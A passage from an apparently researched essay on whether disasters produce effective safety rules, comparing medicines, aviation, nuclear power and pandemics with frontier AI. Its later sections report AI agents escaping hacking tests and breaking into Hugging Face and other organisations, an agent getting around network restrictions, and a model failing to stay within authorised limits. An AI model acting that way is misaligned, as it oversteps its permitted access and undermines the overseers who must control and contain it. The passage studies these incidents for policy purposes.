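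An existing regulator also helped. The FDA could recover the elixir and explain to Congress which powers it had lacked, while steamboat passengers had no such agency. Most of the quick reforms also began with a plan or bill already written, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The 2020 aviation law is a partial exception, but it changed a system that had been certifying aircraft for decades.

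Aviation also had the advantage of many flights, which produce many near misses for every crash. Engineers can correct a fault and use data from millions of later flights to see whether the correction worked. Medicines also produce plenty of evidence, because thousands of patients may take the same drug.

None of the laws required people to give up the technology. Patients could still take sulfanilamide tablets, passengers could still fly, and even the 737 MAX returned to service. These cases give much more reason to hope for compulsory tests and temporary suspensions than for a permanent halt to AI development.

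### Disasters that changed nothing

A list of disasters followed by laws is a biased sample because it leaves out disasters that changed nothing. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars commonly claim new regulation follows a tragedy or scandal. Even if every safety law followed a disaster, most disasters might still lead to no law.

Studying only the disasters that led to lasting laws cannot show whether disasters with an undisputed cause are more likely to lead to such laws. Suppose that 20 out of 100 disasters led to a lasting law, and that all 20 had an undisputed cause. If 40 of the other 80 also had one, then 20 of the 60 disasters with an undisputed cause led to a law, or 33%, compared with 20% of all disasters. If all of the other 80 had one, then knowing that a disaster had an undisputed cause would not help predict whether it led to a law.

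Some deadly medicines in the United States did not lead to lasting safety rules. In 1937 the head of the FDA reminded the public that dinitrophenol, a new drug, had already killed and blinded many people, and that patients were also dying of liver damage from cinchophen. Radium and thyroid preparations had poisoned others. Congress had a reform bill before it for several of those years, but these deaths did not get it passed, even though the FDA already existed. Elixir Sulfanilamide, which did lead to a new law, differed mainly in how quickly it killed and how many of its victims were children.

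Shocking events do not always lead to new safety rules. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The cause was clear, proposals were ready and most Americans supported wider background checks for gun buyers, but the Senate rejected the wider checks four months later. Gun owners were numerous and well organised, whereas few people had wanted to defend untested medicines.

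This bias is less severe in studies that start with events rather than laws, such as Birkland's comparison of disasters and the review of biosecurity events by James and colleagues. Both are less encouraging than the table above, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how often disasters lead to lasting safety rules for new technologies.

### How frontier AI compares

Frontier AI (the most capable general models) has some of the features that helped in the successful cases. Researchers have drafted many proposals, and a few governments have already adopted rules on reporting incidents. Developers can record every action a model takes, so investigators could have more detail than they get from most crashes. Minor failures are also common enough to study. Self-driving cars fit the aviation pattern even better, because they travel many miles and have an established road-safety regulator.

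A record of what an AI system did may not explain why it did it, as Soares and Yudkowsky suggest in their comparison with the Apollo 1 fire. Investigators could see that the 737 MAX software relied on a single sensor. After an AI disaster, they might know exactly which commands a model gave to a power station and still be unable to say whether it would do the same thing elsewhere.

The United States also has no agency that must approve a frontier model before its release, the way the FDA must approve a drug. The European Union comes closer, since its AI Act lets officials demand information about general-purpose models and restrict the models themselves. After an American disaster, Congress might have to create a regulator while also deciding what it should do. When Congress ordered steamboat inspections in 1838, it didn't say what a safe machine was, and boilers kept exploding.

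Recalling an AI model would also be harder. Inspectors prevented many deaths in 1937 by finding almost every bottle of elixir. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them, and inspectors could not recover every copy. A company can shut a model down much more easily if it has kept the weights private and nobody has stolen them.

The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide because companies sold the drug in other countries first. Frontier AI companies often release a model in many countries at once, so a cautious government might get no early warning from abroad. Waiting to approve a model would also not protect a country from an AI system that spread across borders by itself.

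The aviation industry improved safety by learning from frequent accidents, each of which destroyed at most a few aircraft. AI developers can learn the same way from small, visible failures, such as a model deleting a customer's files. They cannot learn this way from an existential catastrophe, and if a system hid its intentions until it was powerful, there might be no smaller failures of the same kind to learn from.

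## Disasters followed by retreat or neglect: nuclear power and pandemics

People who doubt that an AI disaster would lead to good policy often point to nuclear power, the standard example of overreaction, and COVID-19, the standard example of neglect. After reactor accidents, some countries closed working plants and burned more coal, which kills people through air pollution. After COVID-19 killed many millions of people, governments spent fairly little on preventing another pandemic. Both labels considerably oversimplify what happened.

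### Safer reactors after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began when a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake but noticed it in time, and nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island about it.

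The Kemeny Commission blamed poor training and management more than faulty equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, responded with a long list of requirements, including better control rooms, operator training on realistic simulators and emergency plans for the surrounding area. In December 1979 nuclear companies also set up their own watchdog, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends experienced engineers to inspect each plant, grades the results and tells other plants about near misses. The institute cannot fine anyone, but chief executives see one another's grades, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

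Plants ran much better afterwards. The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by 2000. Over the same period, output rose from 56% of the maximum to 88%. These figures mainly measure reliability rather than safety, though each sudden shutdown also gives operators a chance to make mistakes. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, which is a more direct sign of safety. At the worldwide average of one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, there would have been about three.

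The improvement also seems to have lasted despite pressure to cut costs. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites research by the economist Catherine Hausman, who found no detectable decline in safety after American electricity markets were deregulated in the late 1990s.

Serious lapses still happened. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The previous autumn, NRC staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection, but the agency let it keep running into February.

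The nuclear utilities policed one another because they knew an accident at any plant could shut down all the plants. An AI disaster could give AI developers the same motive. But most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by helping another run its reactor safely. AI companies compete directly, and they may not want a rival's engineers inspecting their models.

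### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

Many people believe that Three Mile Island ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. *How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* makes this claim and estimates that the country could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths by replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power. It starts from a goal of 1,000 American plants by 2000.

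Utilities had given up on building anywhere near that many reactors before the accident. According to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, they ordered 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979.

Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, compiled the dates on which companies started, finished and cancelled American reactors. Companies cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, so the Three Mile Island accident could not have caused them.

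Koomey and Hultman think the main causes were economic. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year in the 1960s, but by only about 3% a year after the oil crises of the 1970s. Utilities usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. By 1975 they had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above until at least 1984. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which was ruinous for companies that had to borrow for a decade before selling any power. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, and a 1978 law exposed utilities to competition from independent power producers.

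But 60% of the cancellations came in 1979 or later. Utilities had too much capacity and would probably have cancelled many of these reactors anyway, but nobody can say how many. Koomey and Hultman accept that the new safety rules raised costs and delayed plants already under construction. They also point out that France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays without an accident of their own.

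According to the Roosevelt Institute's *Can China Break Nuclear Power's Cost Curse*, an American reactor cost $1–2 per watt to build, before interest, in the early 1970s and $4–10 by the late 1980s. Delays had also started early, with the average construction time rising from seven years in 1970 to twelve by about 1979, according to Time's figures. The accident made a failing business worse and may have prevented a recovery when demand picked up.

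If nuclear power declined mainly because of weak demand and high costs, a single accident might not stop AI development for long, because AI companies have fast-growing sales and investors eager to fund them.

### Chernobyl and the fossil-fuel lobby

Makarin and colleagues make a stronger case that accidents stopped construction. They tracked the number of operating reactors in all 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant and compared each country's yearly growth before and after Chernobyl. After the accident, countries added an average of 0.30 fewer reactors a year, and the 15 democracies among them added 0.70 fewer. In the other 19 countries, the simplest comparison shows no change, and comparisons that adjust for national income or earlier trends show a smaller fall than in the democracies.

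They then multiplied the average fall by the number of countries and years:

0.301 × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389 missing reactors

Makarin and colleagues estimate 173 missing American reactors by extending the trend from before Chernobyl. This method attributes to Chernobyl everything else that made reactors less attractive after 1986, including slower growth in electricity demand. It also counts reactors when they start operating, many years after utilities order them. American utilities cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, so the supply of new American plants would have run out around 1990 even without Chernobyl.

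An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the fall largely to longer construction delays in democracies. Delays could reduce the number of new reactors almost at once, which helps explain the timing. Chernobyl could also have kept utilities from placing new orders in the 1990s. Both are plausible, but neither supports a figure as precise as 389.

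The paper's evidence on how an accident changes politics is more convincing. Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil-fuel companies with more than 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills. After Chernobyl, but not before, members became less likely to support nuclear power when they received more of this money, and the change was concentrated in close votes. Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other companies, by about 40% in the 1986 election cycle and by about 145% after Fukushima.

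British coal miners' unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, who from 1987 gave many more speeches against nuclear power than their colleagues. They did not talk more about hospitals or health in general, so a broader concern for safety is an unlikely explanation. In the first months after the accident, when the public was most frightened, they had criticized nuclear power no more than others, which suggests that the unions took time to see an opportunity.

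Donations and votes can rise together without one causing the other, because a company may give money to a politician who is already changing sides. Lobbying was also only one route to political change. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that Swedish voters in areas with more fallout from Chernobyl were more likely to vote for the Greens, even after adjusting for earlier opinions on nuclear power. The accident clearly ended the nuclear industry in Italy, where people voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and all reactors had closed by 1990.

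People with something to gain would also try to steer the response to an AI disaster. One AI company could lobby for rules that hurt its rivals, and the industry as a whole has far more money to fight strict laws than reactor builders had in 1986. No industry, though, would profit from a retreat from AI as directly as coal companies did from the retreat from nuclear power.

Makarin and colleagues also argue that the slowdown made producing electricity less safe, because democracies kept old reactors running instead of building better ones. The average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Engineers expect 3 to 60 damaged cores per 100 million reactor-years from newer designs, compared with about 1,000 from older ones. Similar calculations proved too optimistic before Fukushima, however, and American plants became more reliable as they aged. Still, a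 ban on new reactors does not remove the risk from old ones that stay in use.

Stopping new AI models while keeping old ones could reduce risk, because a newer model is usually more capable and the extra capability may be what makes it dangerous. The same policy can have the opposite result for nuclear power, since a newer reactor usually produces the same electricity with better safeguards.

### What the retreat cost

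When countries have fewer reactors, they usually burn more coal and gas. Makarin and colleagues calculate that each nuclear plant saves about 816,000 years of human life by reducing air pollution, so 389 missing reactors would mean a loss of 318 million years. They warn readers not to take this number literally, partly because their pollution data start in 2001. Another reason for caution is that the calculation multiplies an estimate per plant by a number of reactors, and a plant may contain several reactors.

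Japan and Germany offer better evidence, because their governments shut down working reactors after Fukushima. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor was out of service. Power companies replaced nuclear power with fossil fuels, prices rose and people used less electricity. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that the higher prices led to more deaths in very cold weather, presumably because people heated their homes less. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population, and concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had killed more people than the accident.

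That comparison depends on how one counts the accident's victims. Radiation has killed very few people, if any, but the evacuation killed many elderly and sick residents. Officials have attributed more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, although some of these people had fled the tsunami rather than the radiation. The shutdown's toll in the 21 cities is lower than this, and exceeds it only when scaled up to the whole country. Neidell and colleagues left the comparison out of the abstract of their revised paper, published in 2021.

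Prices also rose because the yen fell and Japan had to pay more for imported fuel, and the government was urging people to save electricity for reasons other than price. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution.

A short shutdown was reasonable, because inspectors needed to check whether other plants shared the weaknesses the accident exposed. But no reactor restarted under new safety rules until August 2015, and most of the harm came from the length of the closure.

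Germany decided to give up nuclear power permanently after the Fukushima accident. Its government had extended the lives of its reactors in 2010, but within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down. It closed the last three in April 2023. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, used hourly data on power plants to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, gives figures for 2017, with output in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.

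| Germany in 2017 | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear output | 86.2 TWh | 139.4 TWh |
| Hard coal | 118.3 TWh | 89.8 TWh |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 TWh | 154.3 TWh |
| Gas | 39.8 TWh | 31.6 TWh |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 TWh | 175.8 TWh |
| Net electricity exports | 17.2 TWh | 27.4 TWh |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost nuclear power, and pollution killed about 1,100 more people that year. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from these deaths.

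The table assumes that Germany would have had just as much renewable power if it had kept its reactors. Some people argue that the phase-out encouraged investment in wind and solar. To fully offset the lost nuclear power, the phase-out would have had to cause about 53 TWh of renewable output in 2017, or 30% of the total in the table. It may have caused some of that, but 30% seems too much, because Germany was already subsidizing renewables generously before Fukushima.

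The phase-out also removed the chance of a German meltdown. Jarvis and colleagues say policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the benefit was worth the price. A rough calculation supports them. Germany had closed ten reactors by 2020. At the historical rate of one meltdown per 1,500 reactor-years, they would have had a 0.67% chance of a meltdown each year. If a disaster on the scale of Fukushima costs €500 billion, and two meltdowns in ten are that bad, the expected saving is

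0.67% × 0.2 × €500 billion ≈ €0.7 billion a year

This is well below €3 billion. If every meltdown were that expensive, the saving would be about €3.3 billion, and the phase-out could almost be justified. The answer therefore depends on how bad the worst accidents are, which researchers know least about.

Other estimates of the German toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths in total. The campaign group WePlanet estimates 19,200, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the missing electricity. All of these estimates attribute deaths to the phase-out. The people who died had ordinary heart and lung diseases, and most did not know that energy policy was a cause.

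### The return of nuclear power

Governments have recently become much keener on nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The same month, Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 law that required the country to close its reactors. In January 2026 the operator of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on Japan's west coast. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025.

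According to Physics Today, Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and supplied more than 800,000 homes until it closed in 2019, 15 years before its licence expired. Its owner now plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft, which needs electricity for data centres.

Concern about climate change, the loss of Russian gas and the demand from data centres have all contributed to renewed interest in nuclear power. The reactors' safety record probably helped, but it had been good for decades without prompting many orders. An industry that loses its suppliers and skilled workers is also slow to recover. The Roosevelt Institute reports that two recently completed reactors in Georgia cost more than $15 per watt, several times as much as American reactors did in the early 1970s.

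Restrictions on AI might similarly last until people badly wanted what AI could offer. Safety rules could then come under pressure too, as they did in nuclear power when Trump ordered the NRC in 2025 to reconsider its limits on radiation exposure as well as its deadlines. The long-run value of a halt to AI development would depend on whether researchers used the time to make AI safer.

### What governments spent after COVID-19

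The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, by comparing total deaths with the number expected in normal years. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lost lives and health.

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, protective equipment and early warning. That is 0.4% of Cutler and Summers's figure, so the plan would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of another such pandemic by 0.4 percentage points. The next year the administration asked for $88 billion over five years. Congress approved neither. In December 2022 it passed a law that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness and made other useful changes, but the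 law provided only a small part of the money requested.

International funding fell short by a similar margin. In 2021 a panel advising the G20, a group of large economies, called for at least an extra $15 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022, had attracted about $3 billion in total by the end of 2024.

The United States then gave up some of what it had built. In 2025 the Trump administration left the new White House office largely unstaffed. It also ended 22 projects worth nearly $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that had worked so well against COVID-19. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO.

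### The pandemic treaty and rules for laboratories

In May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement. Countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens quickly, and in return participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it free. The agreement explicitly gives the WHO no authority to order a country to impose lockdowns or vaccinate its people.

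The adopted agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it, and countries cannot sign it until members have adopted an annex on how they would share pathogens and benefits. Negotiators had postponed these details, the most difficult part, and planned to finish the annex by May 2026. The United States, which has many of the leading vaccine companies, took no part in the final stages.

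Rules on risky research have changed since October 2022, when Soares wrote that campaigners had achieved almost nothing. In May 2024 the Biden administration published stricter rules for federally funded experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous. A year later, just before the rules took effect, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and stop funding it in countries such as China. He also gave officials 120 days to replace the new rules, but they missed the deadline.

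The order is a strong response by ordinary standards, but it is hard to call it a good one until the replacement rules exist. Scientists need to know which experiments it covers, since many useful studies also alter viruses. The order also falls far short of the worldwide ban that Soares thought should be easy. The United States had acted sooner after a series of accidents at government laboratories that killed nobody. In October 2014, a few months after those accidents, it stopped funding some of these experiments for three years.

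### The case that governments did learn

A fair assessment of the response includes vaccine research as well as spending plans and treaties. Companies had COVID-19 vaccines ready for use within 11 months of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, compared with a previous record of about four years for a new vaccine. Work on earlier coronaviruses contributed a lot to this speed. After outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, US government researchers found a way to stabilise the protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells, and several companies used the method in 2020. Research that followed two fairly small outbreaks therefore helped save millions of lives, though nobody could have seen this benefit in 2019.

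A small disaster can prepare a country for a larger one, as MERS did in South Korea. The 2015 outbreak killed 38 people there, and the government was badly short of tests. It then changed the law so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In 2020 they approved the first COVID-19 test about two weeks after the country's first case. South Korea had far fewer COVID-19 deaths per person in the first two years of the pandemic than most rich countries.

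The response to COVID-19 also left useful capacity. Factories and regulators now have experience with mRNA vaccines, which companies can redesign for a new virus in days. Many countries test sewage for signs of infection, and many more laboratories can read a virus's genome than before the pandemic. In 2024 WHO members agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on disease outbreaks, and the changes took effect in September 2025.

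Most of this would help people detect and survive a new pandemic but would do little to prevent one. It is still valuable against disease, because a pandemic takes months to spread and a vaccine can save most of its potential victims. The closest equivalents for AI are incident reporting, emergency powers and better methods for controlling models. These could work well against accidents that develop slowly, but a takeover by a superintelligent AI might leave no time to respond.

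Governments also responded to the emergency on an enormous scale, closing schools and borders and spending trillions of dollars to support workers and companies. A government can do this in March and fail to fund prevention two years later because it finds it much easier to act against a danger that people can see, not simply because it is weak or inattentive. Similarly, a government might shut down data centres within a day of an AI disaster, but that would be poor evidence of what it would do about the next generation of models.

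### Origin, fatigue and party loyalty

The dispute over where the virus came from made it harder to agree on prevention. Governments should control the wildlife trade and watch for infections on farms if it jumped from animals, but restrict dangerous experiments if it escaped from a laboratory. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, a WHO expert group concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said China had not provided information needed to rule out a leak.

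Governments did not need to know how the pandemic began before acting. An official who gave each explanation a 50% chance of being right would have reason to take precautions against both, since these cost little compared with a pandemic. But each explanation attracted its own political supporters, and support for a precaution became a sign of which side someone was on. An AI disaster with a disputed cause could divide people in the same way over whether to blame the developer, the user or the model, even though sensible precautions might address all three.

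People were also tired of the subject. By 2022 many associated pandemic policy with closed schools and arguments about masks, and politicians had little to gain by bringing it up. Unlike the boredom in Downs's issue-attention cycle, this fatigue came from dislike of the measures themselves. By September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws limiting public health officials' powers. Some corrected real excesses, but the laws also leave officials with fewer options in a deadlier pandemic.

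Party loyalty even turned some people against the successful Covid vaccines. The first Trump administration paid for much of their development, yet Republicans became less likely than Democrats to take them because expert advice had become associated with the other party. If a government reacted to an AI disaster by cutting off tools that people used every day, voters could become hostile to AI safety in general, and the next government might repeal sensible rules along with the unpopular ones.

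### Strong responses and good responses

People who want to stop the development of more powerful AI can find encouragement in the history of nuclear power. After accidents in other countries, Italy and Germany gave up a useful technology that rich companies wanted to keep. People who think AI will save many lives can take this history as a warning, since frightened governments closed plants that were preventing deaths. Evidence that a disaster could halt AI development does not settle whether a halt would be good, which is what the two groups disagree about.

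Their disagreement depends largely on how much a halt would reduce the risk. Suppose a ten-year halt to AI development delayed medical discoveries that would save a million lives a year, so that ten million more people died. If the halt reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, on average, and would be worth it. If it reduced the chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 and be a terrible mistake. Both halts would look the same in a list of new laws, and newspapers could report either as strong government action.

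The German phase-out also shows that the effect of a halt depends on what replaces the technology. Coal supplied most of the missing power, and closing the reactors would have done much less harm if wind turbines had supplied it instead. A halt to AI development in one country could likewise backfire if less careful companies abroad took over the work. An international halt that countries could verify would avoid this problem, but the pandemic treaty shows how long such agreements can take, even after millions of deaths.

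## What AI accidents have changed so far

No AI accident has yet come close to the disasters in the forecasters' questions, which involved thousands of deaths or at least $1 billion of damage. Past accidents are therefore a weak guide to what such a disaster would change, but they do show how companies, officials and the public have reacted when an AI system did something alarming.

### Self-driving cars

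On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

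Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber took its self-driving cars off public roads for nine months and sold the division in 2020. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Federal accident investigators wanted safety assessments to be compulsory for developers, but the road-safety regulator kept them voluntary and did not require crash reports until 2021. Uber's rival Waymo opened a paid taxi service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, less than nine months after Herzberg's death.

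AAA, the American motoring association, regularly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in May 2018 and was still 71% in early 2019. However, it had been 78% at the start of 2017, so the accident may have mostly reversed a recent decline in fear.

The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged her.

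Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024.

Both accidents did far more damage to the company involved than to the industry. That was reasonable if the fault lay mainly with Uber and Cruise. But if every frontier AI developer shared the same problem, damage confined to one company would leave its rivals free to cause the same kind of accident. California could act quickly because it already issued permits that it could revoke.

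### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack into computer systems. Its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. In August, METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

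On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported a fourth incident in September. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

Investigators have not reported anyone being hurt in these incidents. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That puts the case closer to an AI system breaking a rule to finish its task than to one pursuing its own hidden plan. The case still raises worries about the developers, because OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until a week after the attack. Anthropic's disclosures also make it harder to blame the problem on one careless company.

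The break-in at Hugging Face did well on attribution, one of the eight conditions for a useful warning shot, because OpenAI accepted responsibility within days. It did badly on another condition, making a strong impression, because most people had never used Hugging Face and lost nothing when agents broke into it.

### Three months of reactions

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its agents broke into Hugging Face |
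| 23 July | Two members of the House of Representatives introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins by its models |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |
| About 8 September | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules |
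| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses most work on its most capable models |
| 28 September | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI is shelving GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House |
| 30 September | An official confirms that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies |
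| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

OpenAI's first pause was short and covered only the training that prepares models for release. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after announcing the pause. The September pause was much broader. An agent had got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the agents' probing of government websites.

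OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a company will give up something valuable for safety. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but changed course after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. A similar result might have seemed less serious before July. Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced this decision, and the company could reverse it without asking anyone.

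Coxon's resignation got far more attention than most safety research. His post, which accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligent AI. In the same week, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

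Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In his essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, an agreement among companies about the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic promised to accept evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, and Elon Musk also supported Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

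This partly resembles the earlier example of two companies that would each delay a model if it trusted the other to do the same. After September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each knew that the other had expressed worry publicly. But both promised only to let evaluators in, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a joint delay.

Some people also doubted the companies' motives. Axios reports that many saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing. OpenAI asked Congress for rules that include tests before release, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Such rules might protect a large company from smaller rivals that could not afford to follow them, but they could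 still reduce the risk.

### A bill that might not have covered the break-in

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as a response to the incident. The bill would require the largest AI developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after certain serious incidents, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

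The bill might not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the break-in began during a test.

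This mismatch suggests that much of the bill existed before the incident, since two days is very little time to write one. That would fit Kingdon's account of policy windows, but it also shows that a proposal prepared in advance may not address the problem that occurred. A law designed for products would do little about agents that escape from a laboratory before release, which was the only kind of loss of control seen that summer.

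Other bills followed. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes one that would let people hurt by an AI agent's hacking sue the agent's operator and developer. Another would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites a Semafor report that three senators from both parties were working on a safety bill. Semafor's sources said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in.

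None of these bills had become law by late November. President Trump opposed binding rules, partly because he feared they would give China an advantage. He called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed an accord under which the companies would have internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

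The watchdog that American nuclear companies created after Three Mile Island was also voluntary, but a government regulator that could close reactors backed it. The accord would need similar pressure to be as effective, and Congress may have trouble providing it.

### The new Congress and the president's veto

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Trump can still veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override him, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported an AI law, an override would also need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

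Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he expects that Congress would need another demonstration at least as shocking to override a veto of strong rules. His examples are an incident that interrupts services ordinary people use and, at the extreme, a pandemic caused by AI.

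Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass sooner. Whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and shutdown powers may already have enough support in both parties. Congress could also add measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill. It could also make company staff answer questions under oath. He wants people to draft stronger laws now because he expects a severe incident to bring many legislators who know little about AI into the debate.

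The House has begun some of this preparation through a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues describe as having more than two dozen members from both parties. Besides writing bills, the caucus plans to find out quickly what happened when an AI system fails and to advise Congress on how to respond. This could reduce the confusion that Elmore feared would follow an AI disaster, although a caucus has no power to demand a company's records.

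### What was already under way

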